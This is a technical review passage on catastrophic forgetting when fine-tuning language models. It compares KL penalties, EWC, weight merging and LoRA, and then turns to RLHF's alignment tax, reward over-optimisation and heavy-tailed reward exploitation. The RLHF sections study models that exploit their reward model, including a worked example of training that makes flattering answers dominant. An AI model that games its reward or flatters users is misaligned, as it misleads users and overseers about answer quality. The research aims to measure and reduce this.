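In the first stage, Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small assistant model, to translate Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English, using about a million sentence pairs. They scored translations with COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. They measured retention by the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following. They made 95 training runs to trace how each method trades translation quality against retention.

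Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an estimate of how much that weight matters to earlier abilities. The estimate is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which Scholz and colleagues computed from a sample of Tülu 3, a general instruction dataset.

Plain SFT lowered the general average by 6 to 8 points from 44.9. Each cell in the last three columns shows the points regained relative to plain SFT, followed by the COMET points lost.

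| Language | Points lost under plain SFT | KL penalty | Merging | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 6.3 | 1.1 / 0.3 | 3.2 / 1.0 | 3.8 / 0.6 |
| Arabic | 8.1 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 6.0 / 1.2 | 7.2 / 1.0 |
| Spanish | 7.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 | 4.3 / 0.5 | 6.3 / 0.3 |

These are the settings with the highest sum of COMET and general average. EWC beat merging on both measures in every language. The comparison between merging and the penalty is less clear, because merging regained more general ability but gave up more translation quality. Scholz and colleagues also tried penalties strong enough to hurt translation, and the results still fell below the EWC curve, so too small a λ doesn't fully explain the penalty's weak results.

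For the second stage, they switched to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a million Spanish–English translation examples, half in each direction. They also tested whether the model still followed instructions about how to translate, such as a request for a formal tone.

| Model | COMET | General average | General average without DROP | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 86.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
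| Plain SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 58.6 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty | 86.9 | 57.8 | 59.4 | 32.1 |
| Merging, equal shares | 87.0 | 61.5 | 63.6 | 36.8 |
| EWC, importance from general data | 87.0 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 35.3 |
| EWC, importance from translation instructions | 87.0 | 58.1 | 61.6 | 34.8 |

The fourth column leaves out DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark where the methods' scores ranged from 25 to 66. DROP accounts for about two thirds of the penalty's two-point advantage over plain SFT. Without it, the methods rank in the same order, but the penalty is less than a point ahead of plain SFT.

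The merge did not use the base model. Its second ingredient was a model trained on general instruction data, plus examples of translation instructions. If θ_T is the translation model, θ_G the general one, and both started from θ0, then

½ θ_T + ½ θ_G = θ0 + ½ (θ_T − θ0) + ½ (θ_G − θ0)

This is the usual merge with the base at α = 0.5, plus half of the change from training on the general data. The experiment can't separate the two contributions. Other methods did about as well as the merge. Mixing the general data into the translation data gave an average of 60.0, and LoRA, which needs no extra data, gave 61.3.

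Neither method kept the model's ability to follow instructions about a translation. In an example from Scholz and colleagues, the models are asked to translate "I am with you there, what is your favorite movie?" into formal Spanish. The base model uses the formal "usted", while the fine-tuned model uses the informal "contigo". Accuracy on such requests fell from 86.6% to 56.1% under plain SFT, close to the 50% that a model would score if it ignored the request. It was 56.0% with the KL penalty, 61.0% with merging and 55.5% with EWC. The last column of the table averages this test with two others, on grammatical gender and length. The merged model's average of 36.8 is uncertain because its published gender scores for Spanish and German are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

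### Why the penalty did so little

Scholz and colleagues attribute the weak result to the prompts used for the penalty. Their software computed the KL on the translation data, where the model has to change, so the penalty did not constrain the model's answers to other prompts. Luo and colleagues had reached the same diagnosis for reinforcement learning.

The EWC runs provide a rough check. The Fisher matrix also approximates the KL close to the base model, so EWC with general data roughly resembles a KL penalty on general prompts. When Scholz and colleagues estimated importance from translation instructions instead, the general average dropped from 65.1 to 58.1, almost as low as with the KL penalty. The translation sample was also smaller, with 1,600 examples instead of 10,000, but adding 800 general examples to it brought the average back to 63.3. This suggests that the kind of prompt matters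 more than the number, though the evidence is suggestive at best because much of the recovery came from DROP.

The same runs show that suitable prompts are not always enough. EWC did not preserve translation instructions even when its importance estimates were based on those instructions. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training keeps pushing the weights that carry these instructions too strongly for a fixed penalty to hold them in place. They did not measure how far individual weights moved, so this remains a hypothesis.

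If the prompts are the problem, a KL penalty should work well when the training data resembles the abilities at risk. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on factual questions, such as which country a place is in. The model could already answer 8,000 of them and could not answer another 8,000. They then tested it on other questions of the same kinds that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these questions rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. Training on familiar questions alone left accuracy at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

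Their remedy, which they call self-distillation, is a forward KL penalty with λ = 1. The reference model is a copy saved after one pass through the familiar questions, when the model has learned the format but no new facts. The table compares it with methods that restrict the weights, each at its best setting.

| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
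| Squared distance from the saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Forward KL penalty | 90.8% | 93.4% |

With stronger EWC, the model kept 86.9% of the old facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, keeping about 95% of old facts with the penalty and 85–86% without it. Kaplan and colleagues did not test merging. The closest method in the table is the squared-distance penalty, which barely improved on plain SFT.

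The KL penalty beat EWC in the factual experiments but lost to it in the translation experiments. Both results make sense given the data each method used. In the translation experiments, only EWC used general data. In the factual experiments, both methods used familiar facts, and the KL penalty, which measures changes in the outputs directly, worked better than EWC, which approximates them through the weights. Half of the training data consisted of questions on which the examples and the reference model already agreed, so on that half the penalty protects old knowledge without interfering with new learning.

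The other half is less of an obstacle than λ = 1 might suggest. A network free to fit each answer would minimise the loss by predicting an equal average of the example and the reference model's prediction. If the reference model gives the new answer a probability of 5%, the average gives it 52.5%, which makes it the most likely answer. Kaplan and colleagues sharpened both distributions before comparing them, which would raise this figure somewhat. A test that scores only the top answer would count the fact as learned, although nearly half the probability would still go to the reference model's other answers.

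The choice of reference model also mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues used the original model, the fine-tuned model learned more slowly and kept fewer old facts than with any of the later copies they tried. They suspect the penalty interfered with learning the question format. Scholz and colleagues also used the original model, and a copy saved early in translation training might have worked better.

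Further experiments suggest why limiting output changes helped. Kaplan and colleagues invented places by recombining parts of real names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which country each was in. A million such facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" lowered it by at most 4. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece apparently also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. The damage therefore appears among the plausible answers to familiar questions, which is where this penalty measures divergence. Restricting the KL to the reference model's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, while using 76 random tokens had no effect.

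The old ability in these experiments was narrow, and the training data sampled it well. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, without retuning the penalty. Accuracy on known facts started at about 82% and ended at 85.2% with the penalty and 79.5% without it. Answer quality was about the same. This test used only 229 factual questions and, like the main experiment, did not measure coding or other distant abilities.

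### Adapting a model to Korean

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tried a KL penalty on a harder kind of data, training Qwen 2.5 0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text with the original model as the reference. This is continued pretraining rather than training on example answers, but both use the same next-token loss. They measured learning as the drop in loss on Korean and forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code.

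| Method | Forgetting removed | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Squared distance, strength 30 | 29.3% | 4.4% |
| Squared distance, strength 100 | 64.3% | 15.4% |
| Lower learning rate | 98.8% | 53.8% |

With the penalty, the model hardly changed. Lowering the learning rate instead removed slightly more forgetting and kept nearly half of the learning. The penalty had almost the same effect on OLMo-2-1B, another small open model. Han and colleagues conclude that staying close to the base model's predictions directly conflicts with learning a new domain.

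There is reason to doubt that this holds for weaker penalties. Let u be the model that training would reach without the penalty, and π the best penalised model. Since u was also available, π cannot have a higher total cost:

loss(π) + λ · KL(π) ≤ loss(u) + λ · KL(u)

The learning lost to the penalty, loss(π) − loss(u), is therefore at most λ · KL(u). At λ = 0.1, the penalised model learned about 0.30 nats per token less than the unpenalised one (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If the penalised model had reached the optimum, the unpenalised model's divergence would have to be at least 3 nats per token. But the unpenalised model's loss on Korean had improved by only 0.32 nats, and its reverse KL should be about the same size if its probabilities match the text. Perhaps the software summed the KL over many tokens while averaging the loss, or training stopped far from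 the optimum. Either way, raising λ tenfold changed almost nothing, which suggests every penalty in the experiment was far too strong.

The values of λ are also hard to compare across studies. Scholz and colleagues got their best results between 0.0025 and 0.05, Kaplan and colleagues used 1, and in the Korean experiment 0.1 stopped learning almost completely. A developer would have to search for a suitable value in each new setup.

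Even a well-chosen penalty might have missed much of the damage to English. Han and colleagues traced a large part of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the weights that set each token's score. Every step of training on Korean lowers the scores of incorrect tokens, and it never raises the scores of tokens that don't occur in the Korean text. Each decrease is tiny, but the Adam optimiser rescales updates so that small, consistent gradients produce full-sized steps. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the six models tested, without reducing learning.

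An invented example shows how little of this a penalty on Korean prompts would measure. Suppose that the tokens Korean never uses have a combined probability of 0.1% in a Korean sentence, and training divides their weight by 100. The forward KL is then only about 0.004 nats. In an English sentence, where those tokens had a combined probability of 99.9%, the same reduction would leave them with about 91%, and the KL would be 0.09 nats, or 25 times as large. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the harmful changes affected likely answers on prompts that resembled the training data. In this example, the changes would be hard to detect without testing the model in English.

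Han and colleagues found a simpler remedy for this problem, which was to raise a small constant in Adam, for the output embeddings only, so that tiny gradients no longer produced full-sized steps. In the same comparison as the table, this removed 69.5% of the forgetting with no loss of learning. On Alpaca, which introduced little new vocabulary, it removed only 6–15%, so it is not a general replacement for a penalty or merging.

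### What merging gives up

Han and colleagues also merged a Korean-trained model with its base, in a separate run that included 1% of general text. Their results closely follow a simple approximation in which the loss on old text is a parabola along the line between the models, with its minimum at the base, and the loss on new text is a parabola with its minimum at the fine-tuned model. Under this approximation, a merge at α keeps a fraction α² of the forgetting and loses a fraction (1−α)² of the learning.

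| α | Forgetting removed | Predicted, 1 − α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 75% |

The learning lost was 1% at α = 0.95 and 30% at α = 0.5, against predictions of 0.25% and 25%. The first steps back towards the base therefore lose little learning, and later ones lose more and more. Every setting lost some learning, but the merge at α = 0.5 kept far more than any of the KL penalties. The two experiments used slightly different data, so this comparison is not exact.

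Restoring only some of the weights to their base values was much worse. Resetting the embeddings of tokens absent from the Korean text increased forgetting by 69% at the end of training, even though drift in those embeddings had caused much of the damage. Han and colleagues attribute this to other changes in the model that had compensated for the drift and became mismatched once it was removed. An ordinary merge scales the drift and the compensation together, which may be why performance degrades more gradually.

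Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found a similar trade-off on material closer to the contract-law example. They fine-tuned assistant models on a mixture of legal and general instructions, and tracked a wide range of behaviour with 28 benchmarks. They then used TIES to merge the fine-tuned models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with their originals. Giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share improved legal performance but increased forgetting. They saw the same pattern when they varied the size of LoRA, and concluded that neither merging nor LoRA can separate adaptation from forgetting.

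This result is evidence against the idea that merging usually improves on both endpoints, as it did for the image classifiers of Wortsman and colleagues. It is less useful for choosing between merging and a KL penalty, because every method with an adjustable strength produces some trade-off, and Thede and colleagues did not put a penalty on the same plot. Their version of TIES also kept only the largest 10% of the weight changes, so a plain average, which keeps them all at a reduced size, might lose less legal skill.

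*CapTrack* also shows that a developer who chooses α from a few standard tests can miss large losses elsewhere. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge and 0.7% higher on instruction following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. A developer who looked only at the first two scores would see no reason to merge. Replacing the legal data with general instructions did not consistently reduce forgetting. This is another reason to distinguish merging with the base from merging with a model trained on general data, which has itself drifted somewhat.

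Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, also report that merging does not reliably reduce forgetting, though they add "yet". Their standard is stricter than a change in average score. They count the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, so newly correct answers cannot hide the losses. Lucky guesses can create such changes too, and Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of how many. For questions with k options, and accuracies a before and a′ after, it is

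(1 − a)(1 − a′) / (k − 1)

With four options and a drop from 80% to 70%, guessing alone would turn about 2% of the questions from right to wrong.

### The cost of improbable data

A penalty on the training prompts makes improbable data harder to learn. Suppose the right token's probability has to rise to 90%, and all the other tokens keep their proportions. The reverse KL is 0.37 nats if the token starts at 50%, but 5.9 nats, 16 times as much, if it starts at 0.1%. Text in a language that the base model handles poorly contains many low-probability tokens, while answers in a familiar style contain few. The same λ can therefore be harmless on one dataset and prevent most of the learning on another.

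However, improbable data does not always cause more forgetting. In the first translation stage, training on Amharic improved COMET by 25.9 points and lowered the general average by 6.3, while training on Spanish improved COMET by 4.9 and lowered the average by 7.0. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the model learned a million facts about random identifiers unlike any real place name, with little damage. Forgetting seems to depend as much on what the new data overlaps with as on how unusual it is.

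A penalty on general prompts avoids much of this conflict because the new data rarely requires different answers to them. This is consistent with the results for EWC with general data, which matched the COMET score of plain SFT and kept most of the general average. Developers should therefore judge a KL penalty by its prompts as well as its strength. The translation results are evidence against a penalty on translation prompts, but much weaker evidence about one on a broad sample of old tasks.

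General prompts offer no such protection when the old ability and the new task share the same inputs, as with a request for a formal translation. Selective projection decay did best among the methods that used no examples of these requests, scoring 53.3 on translation instructions, compared with 71.1 for the base. It pulls groups of weights back towards the base only when their updates appear likely to raise the loss. Adding 1,600 examples of such instructions and 800 general ones to the million translations gave a score of 67.0. But when Scholz and colleagues worded the instructions differently in training and testing, the score fell to 33.7, hardly better than plain SFT. The model had mostly learned to respond to particular wordings, so even training on these instructions had not restored its general ability to follow instructions about a translation.

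## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: lost abilities and exploited rewards

RLHF can make a model lose earlier abilities and teach it to exploit its reward. Merging preserved earlier abilities better than a KL penalty did in a comparison by Lin and colleagues, though only on small models. Most of the evidence on exploited rewards concerns the penalty, which worked about as well as stopping the training early in the best-known experiment.

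### The alignment tax

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, then ran RLHF using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a KL penalty towards the supervised model. RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks, a loss they called the alignment tax. The table shows results for the largest, 175-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

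| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF with KL penalty | The same, plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the last column, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective J:

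J(π) + γ · E[log π(x)], averaged over texts x from GPT-3's pretraining data

This term removed the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and human raters liked the answers about as much as before. It helped less when the prompts contained no worked examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the final model 15.2, so SFT had probably caused most of the loss before RLHF began.

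Adding pretraining text restored the lost abilities better than a stronger KL penalty did. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its default, and measured divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the supervised model. Performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. With pretraining text, they found a value of γ that reversed the losses on both benchmarks with little drop in reward.

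The added term is also a divergence penalty, because the average of −log π(x) over pretraining text equals the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the model, plus a constant. It applies to general text, while the ordinary penalty applies to prompts from OpenAI's customers. The result fits the diagnosis by Luo and Scholz and their colleagues that a penalty protects the abilities its prompts cover, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the two terms also use opposite directions of KL.

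The KL penalty still affected answer quality when training included pretraining text. Human ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and highest at about 0.01 to 0.02.

### Merging against the other remedies

Lin and colleagues studied the alignment tax in OpenLLaMA-3B. They first instruction-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and used the result as the base model. They then ran RLHF on public data about which answers people find helpful and harmless. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the model is trained on those answers. They repeated this cycle ten times.

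They tracked reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), French–English translation, and a group of benchmarks they call common sense, which includes school science questions. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores fell steadily. Common sense scores improved at first and then fell too.

They compared merging with early stopping, penalties on the absolute or squared change in the weights, LoRA, a penalty on the squared difference between the two models' outputs, and a running average of the weights during training. Each of these alternatives reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward somewhat. Merging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all of them.

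Most of this comparison is closer to SFT than to reinforcement learning. To test a penalty, Lin and colleagues first ran rejection sampling without it and saved the best answers. They then trained the base model to imitate those answers with the penalty on. The penalty could limit what the model learned from the saved answers, but not affect which answers were sampled.

They also tried mixing in pretraining text, as OpenAI had done, using up to four times as much of it as RLHF data. This beat merging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. At the highest setting, the mix contained about 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, only 0.13% of the original 1.2 trillion, so it may have included too little text relevant to some abilities. In InstructGPT, too, pretraining text fully restored performance on SQuAD but only partly restored translation.

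### The test with PPO

Lin and colleagues tested the KL penalty in a separate experiment with PPO, at strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but merging preserved much more of the model's ability at the same reward.

These strengths make the experiment an informal test of the β/α identity. If PPO had reached the exact optimum at β = 0.05, mixing that model's probabilities with the base's at α = 0.5 and 0.25 would have given the optima at β = 0.1 and 0.2. Merging and the penalty should then have traced roughly the same curve, but they did not. One possible reason is that PPO's noisy updates make random changes to the weights, which can damage old abilities without earning any reward. Merging shrinks these changes along with all the others. A new run with a stronger penalty makes new random changes, and the penalty limits them only when they affect the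 model's outputs on the training prompts. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The result also doesn't show that merging can replace the penalty. In more than 20 runs with β below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward, suddenly refusing to answer or breaking off mid-sentence. The model used for merging had therefore probably been trained with a penalty too, so the experiment supports combining a weak penalty with merging over using a stronger penalty alone.

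The comparison also includes only three penalty strengths, against a whole curve of merged models. Because PPO was unstable, Lin and colleagues ran three random seeds and kept the best model, so luck could have affected any single point on the penalty's curve considerably. A fairer comparison would use more penalty strengths and report every seed.

### Different layers and larger models

Lin and colleagues first tested treating layers differently by setting α between 0.2 and 0.4 and lowering it by 0.1 in the last third or last two thirds of the layers. Some of these combinations beat the curve for plain averaging, and the same ones tended to do well on every benchmark. Their automatic version, which chooses a separate α for each third, improved on plain averaging after rejection sampling, PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without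 a separate reward model.

They then applied the automatic version, with a mean α of 0.2, to two chat models of about 7 billion parameters. One was Zephyr-7B-β, built on Mistral-7B, and the other used Google's Gemma-7B. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
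| Merged | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| Merged | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

All eight scores improved slightly. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, so the larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten answers. More surprisingly, the win rate didn't fall, even though the merged models kept on average only a fifth of the change from preference training. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that doubling β barely affected Zephyr's quality as an assistant. Both results suggest that the original training went further than necessary.

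The advantage may not carry over to current models. These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and an old training recipe. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Merging a model that has been through all of these with its base might remove abilities that later stages added, which a model trained only for helpful conversation never had.

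### When the reward rises and quality falls

In over-optimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. Measuring this with human judges would take many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the result with the gold model.

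The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the reverse KL, the curve for reinforcement learning was close to

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score is back to zero, its starting value, at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far out. In terms of KL, the whole gain has therefore disappeared at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak, whatever the values of a and b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL of 20 and the gain is gone at 148.

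Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were higher and came at a higher KL. More preference data also helped. Making the language model larger did not move the peak much. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the true score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score and never declines.

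Methods without a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

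### What the penalty changes

Gao and colleagues also trained with several strengths of KL penalty. For a given KL, the penalised models had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one but about the same gold scores. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which is why they compare it to early stopping.

The theory of the penalised objective partly explains this result. The optimum π* earns the highest possible proxy reward for its divergence, so a penalty should increase the proxy reward at a given KL, and it did. But the extra reward came from the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at every KL, and they set β to zero in all their other experiments.

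They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, so even the runs with β = 0 could not drift quickly. Their finding is evidence against the idea that a penalty steers training towards better answers. A penalty can still stop the model at a sensible distance from its base, which is useful when the developer has no gold score.

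The sensible distance depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified problem in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A developer who has M comparisons and allows a KL of at most K can gain no more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

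where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum comes from counting. The M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the data contain no information about any others. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N).

Increasing the divergence beyond K = log(1 + 2pM) has no further benefit. If p is 1%, the limit is a KL of 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 with a million, so a hundred times as much data less than doubles it. Aouad and colleagues found that a formula of this form fitted very well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

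These KL values do not transfer to reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues optimised by reweighting the original model's answers or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Taking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of only 5.9. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. A developer can infer from this theory that doubling the data hardly changes the right KL limit, but would have to find the limit itself by experiment.

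### Heavy-tailed errors

A limit on KL restrains exploitation only if large rewards are rare enough under the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the limit can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. In that case, for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target while staying under the limit.

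The proof constructs such a policy by giving answers with rewards above t a total probability of c/t and keeping the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. This raises the average reward by about c. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference model's probability of a reward above t. The table gives the exact KL divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and a light one, P(t) = exp(−t).

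| t | Share of answers above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence goes to zero as the policy targets rarer and larger rewards. With the light tail, this method requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any threshold, and the minimum for any method is 7.6 nats.

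In the last row, the policy gives the same answers as the reference model 99.99% of the time, so its answers are hardly any better. If the enormous rewards are errors, the average reward has risen by 10 without any improvement in the answers. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalised objective has no optimum at any β, because the normalising constant Z in the formula for π* is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite.

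If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality can then grow without limit as β approaches zero, provided quality has no upper bound.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for sampled text were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that fooled the larger model. Giving the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base model but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they searched only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a better search might find worse exploits.

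The theorem only concerns which policies exist. Reinforcement learning would have to sample one of those enormous rewards before it could learn to seek them. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, and a program that scores answers 0 or 1 already has a cap. For ordinary reward models, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured is the more pressing concern, and it occurred despite light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depend on answer quality, because the features a reward model overrates also make answers worse.

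### Merging a model that exploits its reward

Merging weakens habits that exploit the reward, and it has the strongest effect on habits that were rare in the base model. Suppose RLHF has raised the share of flattering answers from 1% to 90%, and the share of well-organised answers from 50% to 90%. If we mix the tuned model's probabilities equally with the base's by averaging the log-odds of each behaviour, flattery falls to 23% and good organisation to 75%. This helps when the exploit was rare in the base and the useful behaviour was common. But a useful skill that RLHF had raised from 1% to 90% would also fall to 23%, because the effect of mixing depends on how rare a behaviour was in the base, not on whether it is good. By the β/α identity, a stronger KL penalty has the same bias at the optimum.

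Mixing would do much more than a KL limit against the rare, enormous rewards of the heavy-tail theorem. In the last row of the table, the probability of the exploiting answers is 1 in 10,000 under the policy and 1 in 10¹⁵ under the reference. An equal mixture would lower the policy's probability to about 3 in 10 billion and cut these answers' contribution to the average reward from at least 10 to almost nothing. Averaging weights only approximates this, and it produces a model no better than the base.

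Merging can't change which answers the model sampled during training. Once a policy has learned to flatter, it samples little else and may miss better kinds of answer it would otherwise have found. A KL penalty applies during training, so in principle it could prevent this, but the gold scores measured by Gao and colleagues show no sign that it did in their experiments.

Stopping early may also be better than merging a late checkpoint back towards the base. The rise and fall of the gold score suggests that models learn real improvements first and exploits later. Suppose that, relative to the base, a checkpoint halfway through training has raised the log-odds of a useful behaviour by 2 and those of an exploit by 0, while the final model has raised both by 3. Merging the final model with the base at α = 2/3 leaves both raised by 2, which matches the early checkpoint on the useful behaviour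 but keeps most of the exploit.

Lin and colleagues did not test any of this directly. They scored most of their merged models with their own reward model, and a model that exploits a reward model also scores well on it. The merged Zephyr models had slightly higher win rates with GPT-4 as the judge, which is only weak evidence that merging can undo some over-optimisation. A researcher could test this properly in the setup of Gao and colleagues by training past the peak in gold score, merging the result with its base at several values of α, and comparing the gold scores with those of earlier checkpoints and penalised models at the same KL.

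### Confidence and variety

Fine-tuning an assistant can also make it overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compares the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of pretrained models and the instruction-tuned versions released by the same companies. The table shows results for four of the paper's seven models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge.

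| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than three points, but the calibration error grew at least sevenfold. If the tuned Gemma 3 12B is overconfident at every confidence level, its 40% accuracy and calibration error of 0.53 imply an average confidence of about 93%.

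Merging the tuned models with their pretrained versions recovered much of the calibration. For the two largest Gemma models, the best merge was also more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either version, beating the tuned model by more than 4 points. The best α was usually about 0.4 to 0.5 for the larger models. With Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, merging at α = 0.7 reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.065. The merged model's accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the tuned one.

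Some of the accuracy gains are probably luck, because Hu and colleagues report the best α from a sweep on the same benchmark. On another test, the merged Llama model beat the tuned one by only 0.3 points. The calibration improvements are much too large to be luck. But if overconfidence is the only problem, developers can correct it more simply with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant. This leaves the model's top answer unchanged, so it can't improve accuracy as merging sometimes did.

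Merging also helped with variety. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several different answers to the same request, some merges of Gemma 3 12B balanced usefulness and variety better than either original model. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to a question, the best merge scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

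These results reflect all training between pretraining and release, so they can't show how much of the overconfidence came from RLHF. Hu and colleagues also did not try a KL penalty. The usual RLHF penalty would have a disadvantage here because it keeps the model close to the supervised model, which already has any overconfidence from SFT. Merging with the pretrained model can reduce that overconfidence, but it also loses some of the instruction following that SFT taught.

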